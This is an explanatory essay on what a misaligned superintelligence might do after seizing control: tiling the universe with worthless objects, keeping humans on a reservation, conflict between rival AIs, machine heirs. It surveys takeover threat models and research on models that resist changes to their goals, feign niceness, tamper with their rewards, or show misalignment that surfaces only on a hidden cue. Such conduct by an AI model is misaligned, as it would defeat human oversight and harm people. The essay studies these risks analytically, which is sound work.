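# What a misaligned superintelligence would do with the world: valueless tiling, human subjugation, conflict and other outcomes compared

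## The question and the outcomes to be compared

A misaligned superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at practically every cognitive task and has goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the early 2000s about whether such a system could take control of the world and how to prevent it. A separate question is what the system would do with the world if it succeeded. The best-known answer is that it would fill the reachable universe with something worthless, with paperclips as the stock example. Other writers expect humans to survive under AI rule, or rival AIs to fight over resources, or machines to build a strange civilisation that has some value. A few worry most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history.

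All of these answers assume a takeover. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely can still ask which of them would be correct if one happened.

### What the terms mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as an intellect far better than the most gifted humans at almost everything, including scientific invention, sound judgement and dealing with people. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Corporations and the scientific community can do things that no single person can, but they don't qualify either, because they are not unified enough to count as one mind (nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community, for example).

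*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation. This excludes some bad futures, such as one in which a dictator has an obedient AI, because a human group still controls the AI. It also excludes worlds in which people sell their influence to AIs that largely keep their side of the bargain, and futures in which digital descendants of humans, such as emulated brains, hold an appreciable share of the power.

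Policy documents more often speak of "loss of control", which also covers much milder events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ even on whether humans could regain control. They then placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes: how many people an event harms and how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt. The chart runs from small deviations up to "strict" loss of control, with human extinction as the example. It is useful for emergency planning but much less so for studying the aftermath of a takeover, because a takeover is already near the far end of both axes. Stix and colleagues also left human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain, so their chart does not cover a world in which people live on without power.

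An AI takeover could leave one AI in charge, or several. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. An AI without rivals would be a singleton, but several AIs that had together taken power from humans might not form one. They could then bargain, race or fight with one another.

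An optimiser is a system that steers the world towards whatever scores highest by its own goal. One way to write such a goal down is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives a very simple one: take every paperclip that ever exists, note how many seconds it lasts, and add up the seconds. If paperclip number 1 lasts t₁ seconds, number 2 lasts t₂ seconds, and so on, then

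U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …

The score is the number of seconds each paperclip lasts, added up over all paperclips. Ten paperclips lasting a hundred seconds each give a total of 1,000, as does one lasting a thousand seconds. A city scores zero whether it is full of people or in ruins. Since the system cannot be sure what its actions will lead to, it picks the action with the highest expected score. It would choose a one per cent chance of a million over a certain 1,000, because the gamble's expected score is 10,000. The score has no upper limit, and each extra second of a paperclip's existence adds as much as the one before, so the system never reaches a point at which it has enough.

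To speak of what such a system "wants" is shorthand for this steering. It carries no claim that the system feels anything.

### Where the paperclips come from

Bostrom used the paperclip example twice in the 2003 paper. He first used it to illustrate that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later used it to show how such a goal could arise by mistake, when a well-meaning team of programmers gets the goal system wrong and the resulting machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

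Yudkowsky had written about paperclips a few months earlier. The earliest message anyone has found is from March 2003, on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Yudkowsky has since complained that the popular version of the story, in which a factory owner tells an AI to make paperclips and gets far too many, misses what he meant. In his version, the makers asked for something else. A team trains a research AI, perhaps just to obey orders safely, and it seems to do so. But training has shaped the system around some criterion that merely coincided with good behaviour, possibly something to do with the counter that recorded its rewards. The developers correct the misbehaviour they can see and miss the rest. As the system grows more capable and begins to rebuild itself, the criterion becomes a goal about the outside world. The arrangement of matter that scores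 highest per gram then happens to be a tiny molecular shape, which might look a little like a paperclip. Yudkowsky now prefers to call these shapes "squiggles".

Those details illustrate the general claim that training can accidentally produce a goal that seems random to humans. Nobody offers them as a prediction.

Both versions end in what people call tiling, in which the system fills all reachable matter with copies of the one arrangement that best serves its goal. The cause still matters to a forecaster. If humans wrote the goal badly (outer misalignment), it is at least about something they had in mind, and a better instruction would have helped. If the goal developed inside the system during training (inner misalignment), a better instruction might have changed nothing, and there is much less reason to expect the goal to involve people at all.

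### Two theses about intelligence and goals

Both stories need a superintelligence with a pointless goal. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) stated in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. It is the standard answer to the objection that nothing so intelligent would pursue something so pointless. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, argues for it by supposing that aliens credibly promise people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would yield, or searching for a plan that yields more, because these are questions of fact. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could, in principle, answer them just as well without being paid. On the weak form of the thesis, such a mind is possible. The strong form adds that it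 need not be twisted or inefficient, and faces no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. It would also not reason its way out of the goal. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want the killings that would follow. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a change to its goal on the same grounds, since a kinder successor would make fewer paperclips.

Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible. People often read more into it, but it doesn't imply anything about which minds anyone will build, or even that every design can take every goal. Yudkowsky mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can only care about functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and that nobody could easily adapt to care about diamonds in the outside world. The thesis also implies that a superintelligence devoted to kindness is as possible as one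 devoted to paperclips. Anyone who moves from "an AI could want anything" to "an AI will want something worthless" is making an additional assumption about how training selects goals, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

The other thesis in Bostrom's 2012 paper, instrumental convergence, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because some things help with almost any goal. These include staying in existence, keeping one's goal intact, getting smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Yudkowsky points out that a paperclip maximiser doesn't need curiosity to study physics. It only needs to work out that studying physics leads to more paperclips. It might pretend to be nice for the time being for the same reason.

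The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this worry projects an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Katja Grace quotes his objection in *Superintelligence 12* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Pinker says that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom would agree, since this is the orthogonality thesis in other words. But instrumental convergence does not depend on a desire for dominance. A system could seize a power station, or buy one, because the electricity would help it achieve some other goal.

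The thesis has exceptions. Grace's notes in *Superintelligence 12* list risk-averse preferences, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil, all of which make large investments in infrastructure less attractive. A more basic limit is that resources serve almost any goal, so an AI's seizure of them reveals little about what it will do with them after a takeover.

### Seven bins for the value of the future

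The two theses leave open what goal a superintelligence would have, so the range of possible futures is wide. In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a scale that sorts these futures into seven categories.

| Bin | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future realises at least 95% of its potential value. |
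| Weak Utopia | The future loses more than 5% of its value, but is at least as good as a reachable universe full of glorious merely-human civilisations, whose people have safer, more fulfilling lives and suffer far fewer senseless misfortunes. |
| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as a reachable universe full of lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person of about 2022. |
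| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience. |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience. Molecular squiggles go here. |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of Strong Dystopia. |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible. |

Soares ranks possible futures in bins, with an empty universe as the zero point, so a future counts as a dystopia only if it is worse than an empty universe. He used the bins to compare four kinds of future: those shaped by humans with well-aimed superintelligence, by humans who never build it, by a random alien species, and by a misaligned AI. He expects a misaligned AI to produce a wasteland of squiggles by default.

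When a reader asked whose idea of value the bins assume, the answer was that each person should use their own. Two people could therefore agree on every physical fact about a future and still put it in different bins. Soares himself welcomes alien minds and ways of life that would baffle people today, but he counts a galaxy of paperclips as waste.

The scale can also mislead anyone whose main interest is survival, because it measures everything against the whole reachable universe. Suppose an AI leaves ten billion people on Earth to live long and happy lives, and turns everything else it can reach into squiggles. That is better than an empty universe, but it falls immensely short of Pretty Good, which requires decent lives nearly everywhere. Because conscious experience takes up almost none of this future, it is classed as Unconscious Meh, the same category as a future in which the AI kills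 everyone on the first day.

### Bostrom's failure types

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts failures by how they come about. The three types have become standard vocabulary.

Perverse instantiation means that an AI achieves what its makers asked for in a way they never wanted. In an example from *Superintelligence 12*, an AI told to make people smile manipulates their facial muscles. A superintelligence would understand what the request meant, but its goal would still be to produce smiles, not to do what the programmers intended when they wrote that goal.

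Infrastructure profusion means that the AI turns most resources into equipment for its goal, at humanity's expense. One example is the paperclip maximiser. Another is an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was unsolved when Bostrom wrote, and converts the solar system into computers to do so. A modest goal does not obviously prevent this. An AI whose only aim is that ten paperclips exist could make ten, count them and be 99.9% sure of the count. Building better instruments and counting again might raise that figure to 99.99%, and since nothing in the goal weighs against the resources used, counting again is always the better choice for the AI. Members of the reading group suggested fixes, such as a goal that settles for 95% certainty or a cap on the energy the AI may use. Another member answered that Bostrom discusses limits of this kind at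 length and still thinks such a system would be extremely hard to contain.

Mind crime means that the AI runs computations that matter morally and mistreats them. It might simulate thousands of people to learn human psychology and then delete them. It might also create suffering minds for blackmail.

One AI could commit all three failures, so these types do not sort the possible futures into separate groups. Perverse instantiation also presupposes an instruction to pervert, so it fits the factory story much better than the squiggle story. Sources also define "malignant", the label that covers all three, differently. Grace describes a malignant failure as one that involves human extinction, whereas the encyclopaedia entry *Malignant AI failure mode* applies the word to any existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects while humans live on. Mind crime hardly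 fits Grace's definition, as one member of the reading group noticed, because real people could carry on as usual while it happened.

The comparison should also include a less obvious failure from Bostrom's 2003 paper, the false utopia. The AI creates a state of affairs that people now might judge desirable, but things essential to human flourishing turn out to be permanently lost.

### Four questions that come apart

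Much of the disagreement about these outcomes comes from treating four questions as one. Who holds power? What happens to the people alive at the time? What becomes of the cosmic resources, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach? Is anyone there to experience the result?

Soares's 2023 essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI wholly indifferent to humanity would destroy it, partly for the energy in the sun and the biosphere, and partly to stop humans from building a rival superintelligence. When challenged in the comments, Soares conceded that humanity might get a small future, on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but added that this hardly matters compared with the fate of the cosmos. A commenter objected that the argument had changed from a case that the AI would kill everyone to a case that things would be bad even if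 it did not. Both claims may be true, but they need separate evidence.

The answers will probably differ. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually use, so an AI with total power and only a slight concern for people might still spare them. It can also be unclear whether a person counts as alive. Redwood Research counts a person as dead if an AI rewires their brain without consent so that they adore it, and as living if they freely agree to continue as a digital copy. A universe full of active machinery might contain more conscious experience than Earth ever has, or none.

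Five short scenarios show how the answers can combine. The last column gives the bin that seems to fit best.

| Scenario | Who holds power | People now alive | Cosmic resources | Who experiences it | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | One AI | All die | Molecular shapes | Nobody | Unconscious Meh |
| Reservation | One AI | Live on Earth without power | Molecular shapes everywhere else | A few billion humans | Unconscious Meh |
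| Machine heirs | AIs with interests of their own | All die | A strange civilisation of some worth | Vast numbers of AI minds | Conscious Meh or better |
| Manufactured bliss | One AI | Bodies survive, rewired minds | Simple, contented minds | Vast numbers, all much alike | Disputed |
| Machine war | Several rival AIs | Most or all die | Weapons, factories, computers | Minds that suffer as tools or hostages | Weak Dystopia |

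In the reservation outcome, humans survive but the rest of the universe is worthless, while in the machine heirs outcome, humans die but the future has some worth. A parent thinking of their children will prefer the reservation. Someone who adds up value across all of space and time may well prefer the heirs. Ranking outcomes by the seven bins also tends to favor the heirs, because the bins give existing people no special weight.

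Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks that something like the machine heirs could arise even from a worthless goal. Machines that only made paperclips might still have to explore, cooperate and fight, and something like a culture could develop as a result. As Arun puts it, "A barren objective does not necessarily produce a barren world." That may be right, but by-products of this kind last only as long as they serve the goal, and a strong enough optimiser would presumably eliminate a culture that reduced its paperclip output. The scenario is more plausible if the AIs value some of those things for their own sake.

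Manufactured bliss could also come about in a less speculative way. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes guesses that if some trace of the developers' human-centred aims ends up in the AI's goal, the usual result would be crude simulated humans who constantly tell the AI how well it is doing. If pleasure is all that matters and these simulated humans feel it, this could be an excellent future, but most people would see it as a false utopia or a horror.

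### The order of an estimate

To judge which outcome is likely, it helps to split the problem by goal. In symbols,

P(outcome | takeover) = Σ P(goal | takeover) × P(outcome | goal, takeover)

where the vertical bar means "given" and the sum runs over all the goals the AI might have. So what the system would want comes first. The condition "given takeover" does some work even at this stage, because AIs that seize the world are not a random sample of the AIs that people might build. Redwood Research gives the case of an impatient AI, one that puts little value on anything far off in time. It would have less reason to take over, particularly if the takeover were slow, and would be readier to accept a deal from humans, so impatient AIs should be rarer among the conquerors than among AIs in general.

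The report next covers what strong pursuit of a goal does to everything the goal omits or gets slightly wrong, and then whether humans survive and how they live if they do. Futures worse than an empty universe need separate treatment because even a small chance of one can dominate the moral stakes. Rivalry among several AIs could change any of these answers, so it is simplest to work out the case of a single AI first and then see what changes. The value of what the AIs build comes late because judging it requires knowing roughly what they build, and the answers can be combined into an overall judgement only after that.

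How precisely to estimate the human part is in dispute. Redwood Research doubts that it deserves much precision, because people's actions probably should not change a great deal whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, or whether they put extinction at 10% or 90%. Even if everyone lived, humanity would have lost its power and most of the value that cosmic resources could have produced. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

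Another commenter there replied that most people care far more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls the cosmos. If that is right, and death is not in fact nearly certain, then telling people it is frightens them about what they care about most in order to win their help with something they care about less. The commenter drew a comparison with climate activists, who should not say that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares answered that many people profess such priorities but would find on reflection that they were mistaken, which is a strong assumption about what other people would conclude.

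Redwood Research seems right that the number of deaths matters little when deciding whether to work on preventing a takeover. Someone who would work to prevent a takeover that kills nine people in ten would probably also work to prevent one that kills a quarter of them and disempowers the rest. The number of deaths matters more when preventing a takeover conflicts with another goal. A government that could make takeover less likely only by making nuclear war more likely would need to know how many people each would kill.

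## Estimating what a misaligned system would want

The estimate starts with the probability of each possible goal, given a takeover. The possible goals are too many to list, but most guesses fall under four hypotheses. The system might have one simple alien goal, many strange goals, distorted versions of human goals, or a desire for reward or for something that went along with reward in training. The hypotheses overlap a little (a craving for praise fits the last two, since humans want praise and it also earns reward), but they assume different things about training and imply different futures.

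### Four hypotheses about the goal

Developers build today's leading systems in two stages. They first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of mostly human text. They then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's outputs and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Both stages use gradient descent, a method that repeatedly makes small changes to billions of numbers inside the model to improve its score. Because only behaviour affects the score, any goal that produces the right behaviour during training can survive it, whatever behaviour that goal would produce elsewhere.

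One hypothesis, which underlies Yudkowsky's squiggles, is that the system adopts as its goal a simple, alien criterion that merely coincided with good behaviour in training. It would then tile the world with whatever meets that criterion, which is an Unconscious Meh outcome. People would survive only if they were useful or not worth the trouble of removing.

Training could instead leave a patchwork of many strange goals, each of which helped somewhere along the way. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and it produced an animal that wants food, status, jokes and music. What a patchwork would do with the universe depends on how the system trades its goals off. If the value of each goal grows in proportion to the matter spent on it, the best plan puts everything into whichever goal pays most per kilogram, which is tiling again. If each goal has diminishing returns, the system will divide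 its resources. Suppose it maximises

V = a₁ ln x₁ + a₂ ln x₂ + …

where x₁ is the amount of matter it gives to goal 1, a₁ is the weight of that goal, and so on. The best split then gives each goal a share of matter equal to its share of the total weight. A goal with 1% of the weight gets 1% of the cosmos, which would be ample for everyone alive if that goal happened to involve keeping them alive. So a patchwork could lead to a varied machine civilisation, with or without humans in it, but it could also lead to squiggles.

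Distorted human goals would come from the text a model is trained on. A model that predicts human writing has to represent kindness, loyalty, approval and revenge, and later training may turn some of these into goals in an exaggerated form or without their usual limits. If this hypothesis is right, the future is more likely to still contain people, or something like people, whether on the reservation, in manufactured bliss or under a tyrant. These outcomes range from much better than squiggles to much worse.

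Reinforcement learning might produce a system that wants the score itself. Such a system could seize the machinery that records its reward, set the number as high as it will go, and use the universe's remaining resources to guard it. That outcome would be as worthless as a galaxy filled with squiggles. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Petersen (2016) gives a small-scale example in which an AI rewarded when its camera shows a big pile of paperclips may learn to stare at photographs. Several separate reward signals would be harder to cheat all at once, and the system might learn something closer to the real task. It might also learn to want proxies, such as finished tasks, passed tests or praise. A system that wants praise has a reason to keep beings who can praise it, or to manufacture them.

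### Evolved minds and trained minds

Soares bases his expectation of squiggles on a comparison between a misaligned AI and a random species of intelligent alien. Evolution selects directly for leaving descendants, and an evolved creature's desires are fragments of that target. Aliens would probably have rough counterparts to some of the human fragments, such as love of one's children. They are also more likely than AIs to have a small genome that builds a large brain, and to have a history of living in societies.

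In Soares's account, concern for strangers required more particular conditions. Our ancestors' success depended on people outside their families, they weren't clever enough to calculate the advantage of each kind act, and there was too little time for selection to weaken their sympathies again. Developers reward an AI for something different, roughly whatever makes it capable soonest, so the fragments of that target it comes to value are much less likely to resemble our values. Soares doubts that rewarding AIs for proliferating in a pen would help, because the pen would differ from evolution in too many other ways. He tentatively guesses that more aliens would build something strange and worthwhile than would build squiggles, but he does not find it plausible that a misaligned AI's values would overlap much with ours.

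The obvious reply is that language models are first trained to imitate people. AI systems' failures so far also look like near misses. A system trained on a virtual boat race learned to go round in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the course. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users who talked about hacking it, a situation in which a person might also be hostile, but not users who asked simple factual questions.

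Predicting something is different from wanting it. Human brains constantly predict what they are about to see and hear, yet hardly anyone longs for accurate predictions. This is a good objection to the claim that imitation gives a model good values. It is less effective against the weaker claim that imitation gives a model human concepts, which later training can then build goals from. Gradient descent works on whatever is already in the model, so a goal built from existing concepts is easier to form than one built from nothing.

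The head start could disappear if reinforcement learning became a much larger part of training than learning from text, or if the system redesigned itself. Soares's argument is therefore more convincing for systems that get most of their abilities from trial and error. Overlap with human values is also not always good. Soares notes that minds that care about the same things we do can make those things far better or far worse, whereas a squiggle maximiser is indifferent to them.

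### What a random goal would predict

Some people who expect squiggles say that the goal will in effect be a random draw from all possible goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has worked out how much anyone could predict in that case. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Sia's desires are a function D that gives a number D(W) to each complete way the world could be, W. The draw has no favourites. Every world has the same expected score, a score is as likely to be above that average as below it by any given amount, and the score of one world reveals nothing about the score of another. Sia then chooses the act A with the highest expected utility,

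EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia does A.

Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With three acts to choose from, each has at least a 25% chance of being the one it most prefers, and with four, at least 12.5%. This assumes that Sia can care about which act it performs as well as about the results. But Gallow does find three biases.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to √(Σ P_A(W)²). That quantity is 1 for an act that is sure to produce one particular world, and ½ for an act that is equally likely to produce any of four worlds. A wider spread makes an act more likely to rank first or last. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, three acts that differ in this way have chances of about 38%, 33% and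 29% of ranking first.

Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. If it keeps them, it gets whichever of two outcomes it prefers. If it changes them, it gets a third outcome, the first prize with new desires. Since we are equally uncertain about how much Sia values each of the three, there is a two in three chance that it prefers to keep its desires.

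The other bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, it will probably wait. This bias differs from self-preservation because it can lead Sia to risk its survival. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. If its desires are random, Sia is more likely to play roulette, because more possible plans begin that way.

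Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving technology or enhancing one's own mind. For example, being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time. Gallow concludes that the biases the paper does find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

A lot depends on Gallow's assumption that knowing how one world scores gives no information about how another scores. A goal such as "more squiggles" violates this assumption, because anyone who knows that a trillion squiggles score well can infer that two trillion score better. Resources help with goals of that kind, but Gallow's draw almost never produces one. So an argument from "the goal will be random" to "the universe will fill with squiggles" needs the extra premise that the goal will be simple and will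 concern the quantity of something. That premise doesn't follow from ignorance about the goal, though it may well be true of an AI that takes over, since such an AI presumably wanted something that control of the world would help it get.

### Whether intelligence would correct the goal

The discussion so far assumes that the system keeps whatever goal training gives it. Several philosophers think a superintelligence would end up with a better one. Petersen starts from the fact that nobody can write a complicated goal into a program in full. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long does, and whether anything does once there is no paper left to clip. The AI must therefore learn the details of its final goal. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and if that standard is another goal, then that other goal was the final one all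 along.

Petersen responds by making coherence the standard. The AI treats none of its beliefs or possible goals as fixed, and makes them fit with each other and with its own future plans. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. This man would book painful surgery for a Tuesday and then, as Sharon Street points out, might have to hire thugs to drag him there, because on the day he would care very much. The man looks less like one agent with an odd preference than like two agents in conflict.

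Petersen then argues that for software that can copy and split itself, no sharp line separates a future self from a successor, or the AI from the predecessors who gave it its goal, including its human designers. An AI that reasons coherently about its goal will therefore incorporate what its designers wanted, then what other people want, which is close to what ethics is. If told to make paperclips, it would end up making useful ones, which require people to use them. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and accepts that the argument fails for a goal simple enough to need no learning.

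The weak step is the inference from shared history to shared goals. People know that natural selection shaped them to reproduce, and they use contraception anyway. An AI could likewise know exactly what its designers meant without adopting it as a goal.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reach a similar conclusion by a different route. Häggström (2021) sets out their argument and rejects it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that escapes human control must have general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do, including ethical reasoning. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at getting what one wants. They argue that an AI with general intelligence could reflect on its goals,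 so if a Go-playing AI can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, it could also realise that killing them is bad.

Häggström answers that a superintelligence could consider the thought that killing everyone is bad and reject it. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "bad" means fewer wins, so if killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, the claim that it is bad is false. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims. Except in unusual cases, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become a protector of ecosystems, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Häggström imagines one such case, in which a stronger AI threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy any paperclips it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser agrees to protect ecosystems instead.

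Häggström admits that the reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of this kind. The reply would fail if moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and philosophers dispute every part of it. Even if it holds, humans might not survive. If the true morality requires maximising pleasure, a morally perfect AI would replace human brains with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

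Häggström seems right about agents with one clear goal. His reply is weaker for a system with conflicting or half-formed goals, because reflection could settle what those goals become. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a middle possibility, in which reflection leads towards one of a limited number of stable sets of goals. If so, developers would have some influence over the result but could not choose it freely. Moral reflection therefore matters most for systems with a patchwork of goals or distorted human goals, and it gives little reason to expect a squiggle maximiser to reform.

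### What current models prefer

Researchers can at least test whether existing models have anything like goals. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes and asked which they would prefer. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, then fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

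P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal averages give 50%, and a gap of one combined standard deviation gives about 84%. If this formula predicts a model's choices well, they are consistent enough to count as a ranking.

A utility function fitted to the models' choices predicted those choices better as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

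OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, although Mazeika and colleagues do not take this as evidence that models actively resist such changes. Larger models also tended to rank outcomes lower the more coercive power those outcomes gave to an AI. The preferences of different models became more similar as the models got larger, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text.

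These preferences look much more like distorted human goals than like a desire for squiggles. But humans wrote all 500 outcomes, and the study gave models no way to express a preference for a particular molecular shape. The study is therefore better evidence that models can have consistent preferences than that those preferences are human.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that the rankings are goals. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models while varying the task around each question, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates between them, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. More capable models were not more stable in a related test of country rankings, where Claude Sonnet 4.6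 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama-8B the least.

A system that has a goal should also work harder to achieve it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven models ranked outcomes consistently, with rankings that predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Judges who could not see the incentive preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Urging the models to try hard improved their work in 25 of the 28, so they were capable of doing better.

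Choices with consequences may be a better guide to what a model wants than its answers to a survey. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) tested this with decisions under uncertainty and reports that preferences inferred from models' choices describe their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences do. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. The models tended to avoid long versions of tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, more than long versions of creative ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The study's scoring implies that models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

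Nearly all the models also liked what Wang and colleagues call "leisure", meaning questions written to elicit the kind of text models produced when they could write about anything. Models usually chose these over every kind of question from real people. This may show only that a model picks the text it was already likely to produce. Still, the models also avoided dull work and disliked real-estate tasks, though nobody rewarded them for either. These preferences favour the patchwork hypothesis, while the avoidance of unwelcome truths looks like a proxy for approval.

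Anthropic reported a stranger tendency in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4 (2025). When two copies of the model talked to each other freely, their conversations often drifted towards gratitude, cosmic unity and silence. Anthropic had not trained for this pattern, which it called "spiritual bliss". The themes are still recognisably human.

### Villains and reckless workers

A 2025 experiment provides more worrying evidence. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models unexpectedly began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow bad habit to something like a bad character.

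The character seems to come from human writing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identified a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that pushes the model towards misalignment. The passages in the training text that activate it most strongly are quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for similar patterns in four models with downloadable weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Strengthening individual patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening them returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the source of the patterns and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

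This supports one of the nastier forms of the hypothesis of distorted human goals. An AI with a villain's goals would not be indifferent to people, and might want them to submit or suffer.

Training that removes misaligned behaviour from ordinary tests does not necessarily remove it from the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes, 80% of them harmless and 20% for poisonous fish dishes. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. Models trained on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation also showed almost no misalignment in standard tests. But when a prompt asked for the answer in the format of code, models trained with only 20% insecure code in the mixture gave misaligned answers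 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not eliminate the problem.

A model could also do serious harm without malicious goals. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a practice network but mistakenly connect the model to a real company's network. If training had taught the model to pursue task completion, it might continue despite clear signs that the target was real. A learned proxy for reward would be enough to explain this failure, without a secret alien goal. But the failure would not rule out a secret goal, because a system that hid one well could behave the same way.

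### Discounting for takeover

The main error to avoid is to treat an AI that has taken over as a typical AI. Most current models are obedient most of the time, and it is tempting to picture the conqueror as a more capable version of them with a few odd tastes. But the takeover is itself evidence about the goal. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | takeover) = P(goal) × P(takeover | goal) / P(takeover)

so any goal that makes a takeover less likely must lose probability. Take Petersen's 30% chance that a superintelligence would be ethical. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an ethical one would seize the world one time in twenty and any other kind one time in two. Among those that do seize it, only about 4% would be ethical.

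The same reasoning undermines some of the reassuring experimental results. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tend to dislike coercive power, but an AI that has taken the world by force either lacks that dislike or has something that outweighs it. Other models pass ordinary tests and misbehave only when a cue appears. This is also worrying, because ordinary tests don't reproduce an opportunity to take over.

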